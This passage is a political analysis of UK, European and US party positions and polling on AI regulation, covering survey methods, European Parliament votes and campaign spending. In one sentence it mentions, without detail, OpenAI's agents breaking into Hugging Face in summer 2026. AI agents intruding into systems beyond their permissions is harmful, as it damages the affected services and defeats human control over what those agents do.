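Diffusion recommends that campaigners use the billionaire argument to unite Green and Reform voters behind AI regulation. But the question did not mention AI, so the answers show attitudes to wealth and business. Its wording was also loaded, since few people would defend "unchecked" power. The seven-point gap between Labour and Reform voters could be due to chance, since the margin of error is roughly nine points, judging by the overall margin Diffusion reports. The gap between Green and Conservative voters is far too large to be chance.

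The experiment is more useful because random assignment means differences between the groups come mainly from the question's wording. Green and Reform voters gave the same answer when the question mentioned the United States, but were 35 points apart when it mentioned China. Probably only about 150 Green voters answered each version, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the main shifts.

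A politician can thus divide or unite the same voters on AI by choosing which foreign rival to talk about. The experiment was about national AI development rather than safety rules, and it named countries rather than parties. A more direct test would be to tell some respondents where their own party stands on a safety law and see whether their answers change. Voters' views of Elon Musk suggest how such a cue might work. Diffusion found that 44% of Reform voters had a favourable view of him, compared with 3% of Green voters, so his support for a policy might attract the first group and repel the second.

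### Voters leaving Labour

Diffusion's most ambitious claim is that worry about AI is changing how people vote. Only about 44% of those who said they voted Labour in 2024 would do so again, and the report says those leaving are markedly more worried about AI than those staying. It argues that trust in the state to act then decides where worried voters go, with those who still have it moving to the Greens and those who have lost it moving to Reform.

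Labour seems to have kept the voters who are more relaxed about technology. People who voted Labour in 2024 were evenly divided on sharing anonymised health records with researchers and companies, while those still intending to vote Labour favoured it by 14 points. This does not show that AI made the others leave, because women were both more worried about AI than men and quicker to abandon Labour, and they may have left for other reasons. When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, AI scored in the low single digits, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 23% for immigration.

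The evidence for the second part is weak. Diffusion compares four regions by the share of people with no trust at all in the government to control AI and by Reform's gains since 2024.

| Region | No trust at all | Reform's gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 |
| North East | 62% | 14 |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 |
| London | 34% | 7 |

If London is excluded, the pattern reverses, and Reform gained most where distrust was lowest. London also differs from the other regions in many ways besides trust, including age and ethnicity.

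The six attitude groups do not fit the claim well either. In the most distrustful group, only 3% trust the government to control AI, but 28% intend to vote Green and 25% Reform. Diffusion presents another group as its example of voters who still believe in the state and are moving to the Greens, but only 10% of that group trust the government on AI, compared with 18% of the public. Reform does best in the oldest group, where two-thirds of people are over 55, so age may explain that result as well as trust does.

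Diffusion also did not weight its sample by how people had voted. Only 14.7% recalled voting Conservative in 2024, against 23.7% who actually did. The report attributes this to faulty memory, a known problem, but the sample may also have contained too few Conservatives. Either way, the report's figures for movement between parties are less reliable than those for the whole public.

In the report's survey, the AI Security Institute had a net favourability of -8, while independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any institution. But 54% of respondents had no opinion of the institute, so a party could attack or defend it without contradicting what most of its voters already think.

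### Who ran the surveys

Most of the organisations behind these surveys have an interest in the answer.

| Survey | Sample and fieldwork | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| NatCen | 3,513 UK adults, recruited at random, November 2024 | Commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has criticised government policy on AI harms, and the Alan Turing Institute |
| Ipsos | 3,727 British people aged 16 and over, recruited at random, May and June 2025 | Published with the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption |
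| UK Compass | 2,911 UK adults from YouGov's online panel, November and December 2025 | Advises politicians, campaigners and funders on building support for regulation |
| The Policy Institute at King's College London | 2,000 UK people aged 16 and over, polled by Opinium, April 2026 | University research on AI and work |

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* found that even people with good personal experiences of AI remained concerned about its effects on society. According to UK Compass, the same research found that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity, and that most people thought government rather than companies should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. These results deserve extra weight because the institute had no obvious reason to want them. In Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, the pollster's own summary, opinion depended on how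 AI was used. While 40% were comfortable with AI that personalises staff training, 56% were uncomfortable with AI that monitors employees' performance.

Diffusion's findings, by contrast, are the ones it needed to support its recommendations, and some of its questions seem designed to make one answer win clearly. Its overall result still agrees with other pollsters' results. It reports that 85% of people want stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% would rely on voluntary guidelines.

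### Comparing Britain with other countries

Research elsewhere also finds people on the left somewhat more supportive of regulation. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in mainland Europe by König, Wurster and Siewert, which found that people on the left were more likely to support stricter AI regulation. They also cite studies, including Hemesath and Tepe's in mainland Europe and Japan, that found a small but statistically significant link between political attitudes and preferences about regulating driverless cars or AI assistants. These technologies are very different from frontier models, and a person's place on a left-right scale is only a rough guide to which party they support.

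Differences in question wording make it hard to rank countries by the size of their party gaps. Within Britain, support for regulation ranges from about two-thirds to 85% depending on the question, a much wider spread than the six points between left and right in the British Social Attitudes study. Comparing a five-point gap in a German poll with a ten-point gap in a French one would therefore be of little use unless both polls had asked the same question at about the same time. Votes in parliament can't replace polls, because the laws South Korea and Italy passed covered much more than regulating AI companies.

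The most recent British survey with published dates, by King's College, ended on 22 April 2026, almost three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot show how that summer's incidents affected opinion. Support for laws had risen from 62% to 72% well before that summer, so the incidents did not create the demand for regulation, but they may have strengthened it or made it a reason to choose one party over another. King's College will repeat its questions, and a later round could show whether opinion has moved.

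## Whether Europe's populist right could make AI safety a partisan issue

Reform UK's supporters distrust most of the institutions that might control AI, but many supporters also want protection from new technology. The party could therefore campaign against AI rules or for much stricter ones, and populist-right parties elsewhere in Europe have a similar choice. By December 2026 none of the large parties seemed to have made frontier AI a leading cause. Their votes on EU law have been mixed, but they lean towards deregulation in speeches on energy, free speech and Brussels.

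### The record of six parties

Europe's main populist-right parties are Nigel Farage's Reform UK, the AfD (Alternative for Germany), the National Rally in France, Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, Vox in Spain and Geert Wilders's Freedom Party in the Netherlands. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists how each member voted on the final AI Act in March 2024. Totals by group and by country allow only a good guess at how most parties voted in the final vote on the Digital Omnibus in June 2026.

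| Party | AI Act, March 2024 | Digital Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Rally | For | Almost certainly abstained |
| Brothers of Italy | For | Probably abstained |
| AfD | Abstained | Abstained, with its whole group |
| Vox | Abstained | Unclear; most of its group abstained |
| Dutch Freedom Party | No members left | Probably against |
| Reform UK | Outside the EU | Outside the EU |

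All 17 National Rally members who took part, including the party's president, Jordan Bardella, voted for the AI Act. The nine AfD members and four Vox members abstained. Wilders's party had lost its only member to a smaller rival, Forum for Democracy, and he voted against. Roll calls don't record reasons, so these votes show only that the populist right did not vote as a bloc.

The guesses about 2026 come from comparing vote counts with seat counts. In Italy, 32 members abstained, the number of seats that Brothers of Italy and its ally, the League, won together in 2024. Six Dutch members voted against, and the Freedom Party had won six seats.

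Reform UK's position on testing frontier AI models is unclear. It has had no frontier AI bill to vote on and made no AI pledge in 2024. The party does favour using AI, and in 2025 it sent a team to look for waste with the help of AI at Kent County Council, which it had just won.

### The European Parliament's votes by group

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups of like-minded national parties. The European People's Party (EPP) is the centre-right group and includes Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats. Brothers of Italy belongs to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), alongside some more conventional conservatives. The National Rally and the AfD sat in Identity and Democracy until 2024. The National Rally then joined Patriots for Europe, along with Vox and Wilders's party, while the AfD helped found Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN).

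The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The June 2023 vote was on Parliament's own draft of the AI Act. All the figures come from HowTheyVote.eu. Those for June 2023 and March 2024 are on separate pages, both titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and those for June 2026 are on the page titled *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

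| Group | Draft AI Act, June 2023 | Final AI Act, March 2024 | Digital Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 131 / 6 / 11 | 153 / 1 / 4 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 126 / 2 / 1 | 129 / 0 / 1 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 85 / 1 / 7 | 80 / 2 / 7 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens | 65 / 0 / 1 | 58 / 6 / 0 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | 14 / 2 / 20 | 4 / 21 / 4 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
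| ECR | 37 / 8 / 16 | 38 / 8 / 13 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Identity and Democracy | 17 / 3 / 29 | 41 / 1 / 11 | Dissolved |
| Patriots for Europe | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| ESN | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| No group | 24 / 6 / 8 | 20 / 7 / 9 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| Total | 499 / 28 / 93 | 523 / 46 / 49 | 423 / 57 / 174 |

Between the votes on the draft and final AI Act, support in Identity and Democracy rose from 35% to 77%, while support in The Left fell from 39% to 14%. Both versions imposed duties on general-purpose models, so frontier rules are unlikely to explain these shifts. The draft would have banned biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places, but the final Act only limited its use by the police. Left and right have long disagreed about police powers, and British survey respondents were also much further apart on police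 facial recognition than on chatbots.

In June 2026 the right objected that the Omnibus did not go far enough. In *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots, ESN and the liberal Renew group also thought it too timid. The Patriots asked Parliament to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though they welcomed the ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs.

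These complaints hardly concerned frontier AI, which the Omnibus left almost untouched. The ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* regretted missed chances to help small and medium-sized companies, few of which will ever train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The right had also been more cooperative earlier in the process. The ECR Group supported Parliament's negotiating position at committee stage, according to its *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. Parliament adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EPP, Socialists, Renew and Greens have only about 450 seats, so well over 100 votes must have come from outside those groups.

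The EPP matters more than any populist party for the future of the EU rules, because it can choose its partners. With the ECR, the Patriots and ESN, it has a narrow majority of 377 of the 718 seats listed for the June vote. In November 2025 it used these groups' votes to cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their suppliers, by 382 to 249 (Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots*, 2025). A year later it used them again to speed up environmental assessments, by 367 to 268 (Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*).

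On AI, the EPP sided with the centre instead. The Socialists and most Greens were willing to accept a delay to the high-risk duties, partly because the same law banned the undressing tools, so the EPP didn't need the right's votes. The ECR hopes to change this. In its statement on the Omnibus, it recalled that it had helped to move parts of the EPP and Renew on migration and promised to do the same on economic policy. If it succeeds, the EPP could weaken the frontier rules with right-wing votes, even if no populist party campaigns on them.

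### How the populist right could come to oppose AI safety

Several of these parties have courted Donald Trump's movement, which treats European technology rules as an attack on American companies. Elon Musk spoke by video at an AfD rally in January 2025. Two weeks later Vox hosted Wilders, Marine Le Pen and other Patriots leaders in Madrid under the slogan "Make Europe Great Again". A party that admires Trump could borrow his objections to AI regulation without thinking much about frontier models.

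Robert Jenrick, a former Conservative minister who is now Reform UK's Treasury spokesman, came close to making AI safety a partisan issue in a speech at the Centre for Policy Studies, a free-market think tank, reported on 1 December 2026. He argued that if Britain had to lean towards any bloc, it should choose the one "where the capital is deepest and the regulation is lightest", meaning America and the English-speaking world. Lynch's *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws* does not report any mention of AI, but Jenrick also praised the place where "the trillion-dollar companies are being built", and many of those companies depend on AI.

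Jenrick named 25 laws inherited from the EU that Reform would repeal on entering government. They include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies, including AI developers, may use personal data. Repeal would affect AI companies considerably, but not the AI Security Institute, which does not depend on EU law.

Populist parties could also oppose AI safety policy on free speech grounds. Reform already opposes the Online Safety Act for this reason, though most other parties support it. The Conservatives passed the Act in 2023 with Labour's backing, and within days of its main child protection duties taking effect in July 2025, Reform promised to repeal it. Yet voters of all parties put protecting children first when asked about technology. The AfD makes a similar case against the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Frontier testing gives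 such parties less to attack, especially since Labour ruled out work on freedom of speech at the British institute.

The populist right already campaigns for cheap energy, and data centres need a great deal of electricity, so a party opposed to climate policy can present itself as the friend of AI investment. Britain's Conservatives have begun to argue this too. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned in July 2026 that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates, and called for lower energy costs (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). Julia Lopez, the Conservative technology spokeswoman, likewise blamed Labour for costly energy and "regulatory uncertainty" (LBC, *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing*, 2026). Neither was attacking the institute their party founded, but "overregulation" is vague enough that the party could use the same argument to oppose a future law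 on frontier models.

The energy argument faces a difficulty in rural areas. Reform's deputy leader, Richard Tice, has campaigned against pylons and solar farms in Lincolnshire, where he is an MP. Rural voters who dislike pylons may not welcome data centres either, as Republicans have found in the United States.

### How the same parties could come to demand strict control

Populist parties campaign against distant and powerful elites, and the heads of a few American AI companies fit that description. In the UK Compass survey, a small majority of Reform voters preferred reining in billionaires to backing business, though the question did not mention AI. Some politicians on the right have taken this position on frontier AI itself, including Josh Hawley in the American Senate and the four Conservative MPs in Canada who signed a call to ban superintelligence.

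Fear of job losses could push Reform in the same direction. The party accepts state intervention when industrial jobs are at stake, and in April 2025 Farage called on the government to nationalise British Steel. The party might respond to mass redundancies caused by AI as it did to the threat to steelworkers. A campaign to protect jobs would probably lead to taxes or limits on automation before it led to safety tests, so it would help frontier policy only indirectly.

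National sovereignty can support either side. Jenrick told the same audience that a medium-sized power should "be a sovereign one" and should lean towards America. These aims conflict on AI, because the Trump administration twice moved to restrict foreign access to new American models in 2026, the second time to the British institute's disadvantage. A nationalist could reasonably conclude that Britain needs its own models and the legal power to test everyone else's.

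The French case is similar. Bardella withdrew from a conference of American conservatives in February 2025 after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, made a gesture that Bardella associated with Nazism. The National Rally presents itself as the defender of French independence, which may help explain why it voted for the AI Act but two years later refused to support the Omnibus compromise, which its group thought left too much regulation in place. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that French Socialists and liberals also largely abstained on the Omnibus, so the National Rally did not stand out among French parties.

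Religious objections to AI have had the most influence in Italy. Meloni invited Pope Francis to speak about AI at the G7 summit in June 2024, where he called for human control over the technology and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded him in 2025, gave AI as one reason for his choice of name, since Leo XIII had written about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. Catholic teaching gives Brothers of Italy, Vox and parts of the National Rally a conservative case for limiting AI that is independent of the EU. Reform UK has less religious tradition to draw on because the UK is far more secular.

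### What Meloni's party has done in office

Meloni's government is the best European example of the populist right handling frontier AI, and its record resembles that of its centrist neighbours. In September 2023 Meloni told the UN General Assembly that AI needed global governance to keep it within ethical limits. Two months later her government joined France and Germany in opposing binding rules on foundation models. But it then accepted the AI Act, and Italy's own AI law added no duties for frontier developers.

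Meloni is friendly with Trump and attended his inauguration in January 2025, but three weeks later Italy signed the Paris summit declaration that his administration refused to sign. Hungary signed too, under Viktor Orbán, Trump's closest ally in the EU at the time. In early 2026 Meloni agreed with other EU leaders to continue simplifying EU rules, while her party's members of the European Parliament seem to have abstained on the result because it was too weak. Her party could thus compromise in government and still protest in Parliament, where its votes weren't needed.

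The Dutch Freedom Party was the largest party in the governing coalition from July 2024 to June 2025, and one of its members, Zsolt Szabó, was the state secretary responsible for digital policy. The Netherlands continued to prepare for the AI Act under him. The party's leader, Geert Wilders, brought the government down over asylum policy.

Both cases are only partly reassuring, because EU rules limited what either party could undo. A Reform government in Britain would face no such limit and could close the institute by ministerial decision, so British policy is much more exposed to a populist victory than Italian policy was.

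### The break over the Climate Change Act

Nearly unanimous agreement on a policy can end, as it did on climate in Britain. In October 2008 the House of Commons gave the Climate Change Act its third reading by 463 votes to three. The Labour government's bill committed Britain to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050 and set up an independent committee to advise on five-year limits on emissions. The Conservatives, then in opposition under David Cameron, had called for such a law and competed with Labour to appear greener. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, and MPs approved it without a recorded vote.

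The Conservatives retreated in stages. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol cars by five years. In March 2025 Badenoch said that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible, and in October she promised to repeal the Act, which May publicly condemned. By then Reform UK, which wanted to scrap net zero, was leading the national polls and taking many former Conservative voters.

The break had several conditions, and not all of them hold for frontier AI.

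| Condition | Climate policy by 2025 | Frontier AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that voters notice | Levies on energy bills, plans to replace boilers and petrol cars | Almost none; the institute costs a few pounds a year per household |
| A law to repeal | Binding targets in an act of Parliament | None in Britain; the AI Act in the EU |
| A rival party winning votes on the issue | Reform UK, firmly opposed to net zero | Reform is strong but has no clear position |
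| Organised critics in the centre-right party | The Net Zero Scrutiny Group of Conservative MPs | No obvious equivalent; some Conservatives want stricter rules |
| Association with the other side | Labour's clean power target | Partly, since Burnham has made AI safety his own cause |
| A foreign example | Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement | Trump's rejection of global AI rules |

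The largest difference between AI safety and net zero is the cost to voters. Net zero eventually affected their heating and cars, whereas a testing law would bind a handful of companies. If data centres raise electricity bills, voters may well blame AI companies and ask for more control of them. Climate costs had the opposite effect, because voters could blame the climate policy itself.

A frontier AI law would change the second condition by giving an opposition party something specific to promise to repeal. The risk seems worth taking, since the climate law was still in force more than a year after Badenoch promised to repeal it, and no similar law protects the institute.

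Public opinion protects AI safety policy from partisanship less than the surveys might suggest. When Badenoch abandoned the climate consensus, polls generally still found more supporters than opponents of net zero, but she was competing with Reform for voters among whom opposition was much stronger. The equivalent for AI would be a large group of right-wing voters who saw safety rules as a threat to their income or freedom, and the British surveys found no such group. The climate consensus lasted 17 years, but the Conservatives moved from postponing some measures to opposing the Climate Change Act in only two.

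### Signs to look for in 2027

French voters will choose Macron's successor in the spring. The clearest sign of a partisan split over AI safety would be a National Rally promise to suspend the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, or to abolish INESIA, the French evaluation institute, which a new government could easily close. Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the Socialists have asked for stricter controls, so such a promise would openly divide left and right. The National Rally could instead demand French testing of American models, in which case the parties would still be competing over who best protects the country. If the party said nothing, that would suggest it sees few votes in the subject.

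Spain must also hold a general election by August 2027, and Italy by December 2027. In Spain, the centre-right People's Party may need Vox to form a government, so a coalition agreement could show whether Vox asks for anything on AI.

A further omnibus, of the sort Merz has promised, could reopen the chapter on general-purpose models. If the EPP then passed amendments to that chapter in the European Parliament with the ECR, Patriots and ESN against the Socialists and Greens, as it did on environmental assessments, frontier AI would have become a partisan issue in Brussels. Such a vote would matter more than speeches. Another delay to the high-risk duties would be weaker evidence, since governments of both left and right supported the last one.

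Britain has no general election due until 2029, so signs of a partisan split will be less formal there. A Reform pledge to close the institute, or to leave any agreement reached at the G20 summit in Manchester, would be a stronger sign than general praise of light regulation. The Conservatives' reaction might matter even more, because cross-party agreement on climate broke down when the mainstream party followed its rival. If Labour introduces a frontier AI bill, Reform and the Conservatives will have to take a position when it is voted on at second reading.

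Polls can show whether voters are following party leaders on AI. The British Social Attitudes survey found a six-point gap between left and right on laws for AI in 2024, before any party leader had campaigned on the question. If the gap on the same question is 15 or 20 points in the next round, party leaders have probably begun to change their supporters' minds.

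## Why the United States diverged

American party leaders took opposite sides on AI policy while most of their voters still agreed that AI needed rules. The United States diverged only partly from other countries, because Donald Trump kept the federal testing institute, and the Canadian and Australian governments also gave up planned rules. But of the nine countries compared here, the United States is the only one where a new government cancelled duties on frontier AI that were already in force and then tried to stop other authorities from imposing their own. There are six main explanations, and most of them also imply something about what to expect in other countries.

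### How a new issue becomes partisan

AI was not a partisan issue in Congress at first. In 2024 House leaders from both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and according to one of the Democrats, all 24 supported its 85 recommendations. Two years later Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills for *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur called her method subjective, and after Democratic staff objected to the label "critical", she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". A member who likes AI may also want the government to test frontier models, so the figures reflect attitudes to the industry more than views on safety policy.

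Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the earlier, less partisan period in the American states. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed. They identified four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how politicians define the problem, how strong a policy tool they choose, which interest groups get involved, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

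Some Idaho legislators wanted the software that courts used to assess defendants before trial to be open to scrutiny. They avoided a party dispute by presenting this as a question of good government instead of criminal justice reform, on which the parties already disagreed. The cash bail industry also had a reason to support regulation, because the software threatened its business. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement may not last once lawmakers move from transparency to stronger rules. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and they studied only bills that passed, so they can't tell how often party conflict killed a bill.

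Their account fits Joe Biden's executive order well. The order combined frontier testing with civil rights, which Democrats had long championed, and it used compulsory reporting, a fairly strong tool. Trump cancelled the order but kept voluntary testing, a weaker tool that his officials could describe as a national security measure.

Commentators disagree about whether this partisan split was inevitable. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* that either party could have become the pro-AI one, since both could appeal to AI's geopolitical benefits or to the jobs it threatened. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attributed the split to the parties' historical positions on technology, with Republicans skeptical of regulation and Democrats stressing consumer protection. If they are right,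 conservative parties in other countries should also tend to be skeptical of AI regulation.

### Policy made by executive order

The simplest explanation is that Biden acted by executive order, which his successor could cancel with a signature. While the order was still in force, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to making AI law by decree. Later events support his objection. The federal reporting duties ended on Trump's first day back in office, but California's frontier AI law, which Trump could attack only through the courts and federal agencies, remains in place.

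Trump faces the same difficulty with his own orders. He issued the December 2025 order against state AI laws after Congress declined to override them, and Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes it as a stopgap that long court battles could weaken. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 alone, so a president who wanted a single national policy had good reason to seek a statute.

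Trump could end the reporting duties quickly because they rested on an executive order, but that does not explain why he wanted to. Presidents often keep their predecessors' orders. Bill Clinton's 1993 order on how the White House reviews new regulations, for example, is still in force after several changes of party. Trump's officials also kept the American testing institute, although it too had no statute behind it.

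If the American reversal happened because the policy had no statute behind it, policies without a statute should also be the ones that disappear in other countries. Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham could each have closed the British institute without a vote in Parliament, but both kept it. South Korea's law survived a change of president, as expected, but Lee Jae-myung's party had the votes to amend or repeal it and chose to keep it. The lack of a statute seems to have been necessary for such a fast reversal, but it was not enough to cause one.

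### Rivalry around the president

In a two-party system with a powerful president, the opposition may gain by attacking whatever the president supports. The political scientist Frances Lee argues in *Beyond Ideology* that many party battles in the US Senate come from competition for power rather than from disagreement about the role of government. In her account, presidential leadership polarizes legislators because their treatment of the president's agenda can affect his public standing. This can happen even on issues with broad support. On this view, Republicans opposed Biden's order largely because it was Biden's, and Democrats may come to distrust AI policies that Trump introduces.

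The timing of changes in opinion is consistent with this. Republicans and Democrats held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats had become far more negative by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Axios (2026), which ran the underlying poll with Harris, reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology may be reassuring Republicans.

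But Democrats may have been reacting as much to the companies, whose leaders had openly courted Trump, as to the president. Party differences may also have other causes. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that differences in how much Republicans and Democrats use AI mostly reflect their education and jobs. Perceived risk to one's job was an exception: the parties' supporters did not differ measurably on it through 2025, but they differed by 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

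South Korea is the hardest case for this explanation. It has a powerful elected president and a parliament dominated by two rival parties, yet those parties passed the AI Basic Act together after parliament had impeached the president. The United States also had a divided government in 2024, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI.

The United States may have diverged partly because President Biden set AI policy by executive order. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol needed the votes of the opposition Democratic Party to get an AI law, and the party needed his signature. In the United States, Democrats had already obtained much of what they wanted without Congress, and Republicans had a presidential order to campaign against. Governing by order made the policy easy to cancel, and it may also have removed a reason for the parties to bargain.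 This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from one comparison.

Opposition parties resist government bills in parliamentary systems too. In Canada, the Conservatives and the New Democrats both fought parts of the Liberals' AI bill, though much of their objection concerned its privacy provisions and the minister's powers. The United States differs because the opposition promised to abolish an existing policy and then won the power to do it.

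### Campaign money

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, an industry super PAC launched in August 2025, copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and punished hostile ones. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

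| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light set of federal rules | More government oversight of AI |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and AI safety advocates |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with some races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

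The spending and results figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised earlier in the campaign, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

Leading the Future's better success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, so it is hard to treat spending as decisive even in the most prominent race.

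Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and that Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

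Some candidates also disagreed with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's Republican governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Money may matter more inside Congress than at elections. A federal law must pass both houses and avoid a veto, so a group that wants no law has several chances to stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expected members to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it.

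The super PACs came too late to explain the American reversal. In July 2024, a year before Leading the Future existed, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order. Individual donors are a better candidate, because Andreessen and Horowitz publicly backed Trump that same month and cited AI policy as one of their reasons. Miller and colleagues report that the two gave $116 million to the 2026 campaigns, mainly to Republicans. Such donations could strengthen a Republican president's dislike of regulation, but they don't show that he would otherwise have kept Biden's order.

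The super PACs probably do more to blur the party division than to create it. Leading the Future has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group judges candidates of both parties by whether they oppose a patchwork of state rules. Public First also backed Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks.

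Limits on campaign money have not secured binding AI rules in Canada or Britain, which weakens the case that such money explains the American divergence. Canada bans companies from giving to federal parties, but Carney's government still abandoned the AI bill. British law caps each party's national campaign spending at roughly £34 million, less than either American network spent, but Labour never introduced its frontier bill. Companies can also influence a government through lobbying and the promise of investment.

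### American companies and the race with China

Most of the companies that frontier rules would bind are American, so a president who loosens the rules helps his own country's industry, while European governments can regulate the same companies with less harm to their own industries. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS that AI was "an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue". *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored statements by members of Congress and found that both parties concentrate on China. The most conservative members were more likely to discuss AI only in terms of China, though the data were noisy.

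The presence of major AI companies in the United States and the race with China may explain why American politicians in general are cautious about regulating AI, but they don't easily explain why policy changed in January 2025. The companies were also American when Biden imposed reporting duties, and his officials worried about China too. Fear of losing the race grew when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model on the day of Trump's inauguration, but Republicans had promised six months earlier to repeal Biden's executive order.

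A comparison within the United States also counts against it. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it has the most to lose if rules drive AI companies away, yet it passed the country's first major law on frontier developers.

The explanation implies that countries without frontier companies will regulate most readily. The European Union did regulate, but Britain, Canada and Australia did not. LabourList's opinion article *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argues that Britain depends too heavily on American technology investment to risk policies that cut it off from the companies, which is one reason it might hesitate. So the industry's location can discourage regulation both in the country that has the companies and in countries that want their investment.

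### Biden, "woke AI" and the safety donors

Another explanation is that Republicans came to associate AI safety with Democrats. They complained about ideology in their 2024 platform, as Trump did in the order that replaced Biden's. On this reading, Republicans objected mainly to the provisions on discrimination and to "woke AI", their term for chatbots that seemed to favour progressive views, and the frontier duties disappeared because they were in the same Biden order.

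The safety movement's funding made it easier to associate with Democrats. Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest funders of AI safety research, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to Democrats. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Anthropic's relations with the administration worsened in early 2026, when, according to Axios, the company refused to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

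The strongest evidence for this explanation is that Trump's officials removed the word "safety" from the institute's name but went on testing models for many of the same dangers. The Republican objection also seems to have been stronger among leaders than voters. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (July 2024), an account of a poll, reports that only 43% of Republicans favoured repealing Biden's order and only 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulation entirely. The account survives as an anonymous repost, so the figures deserve some caution.

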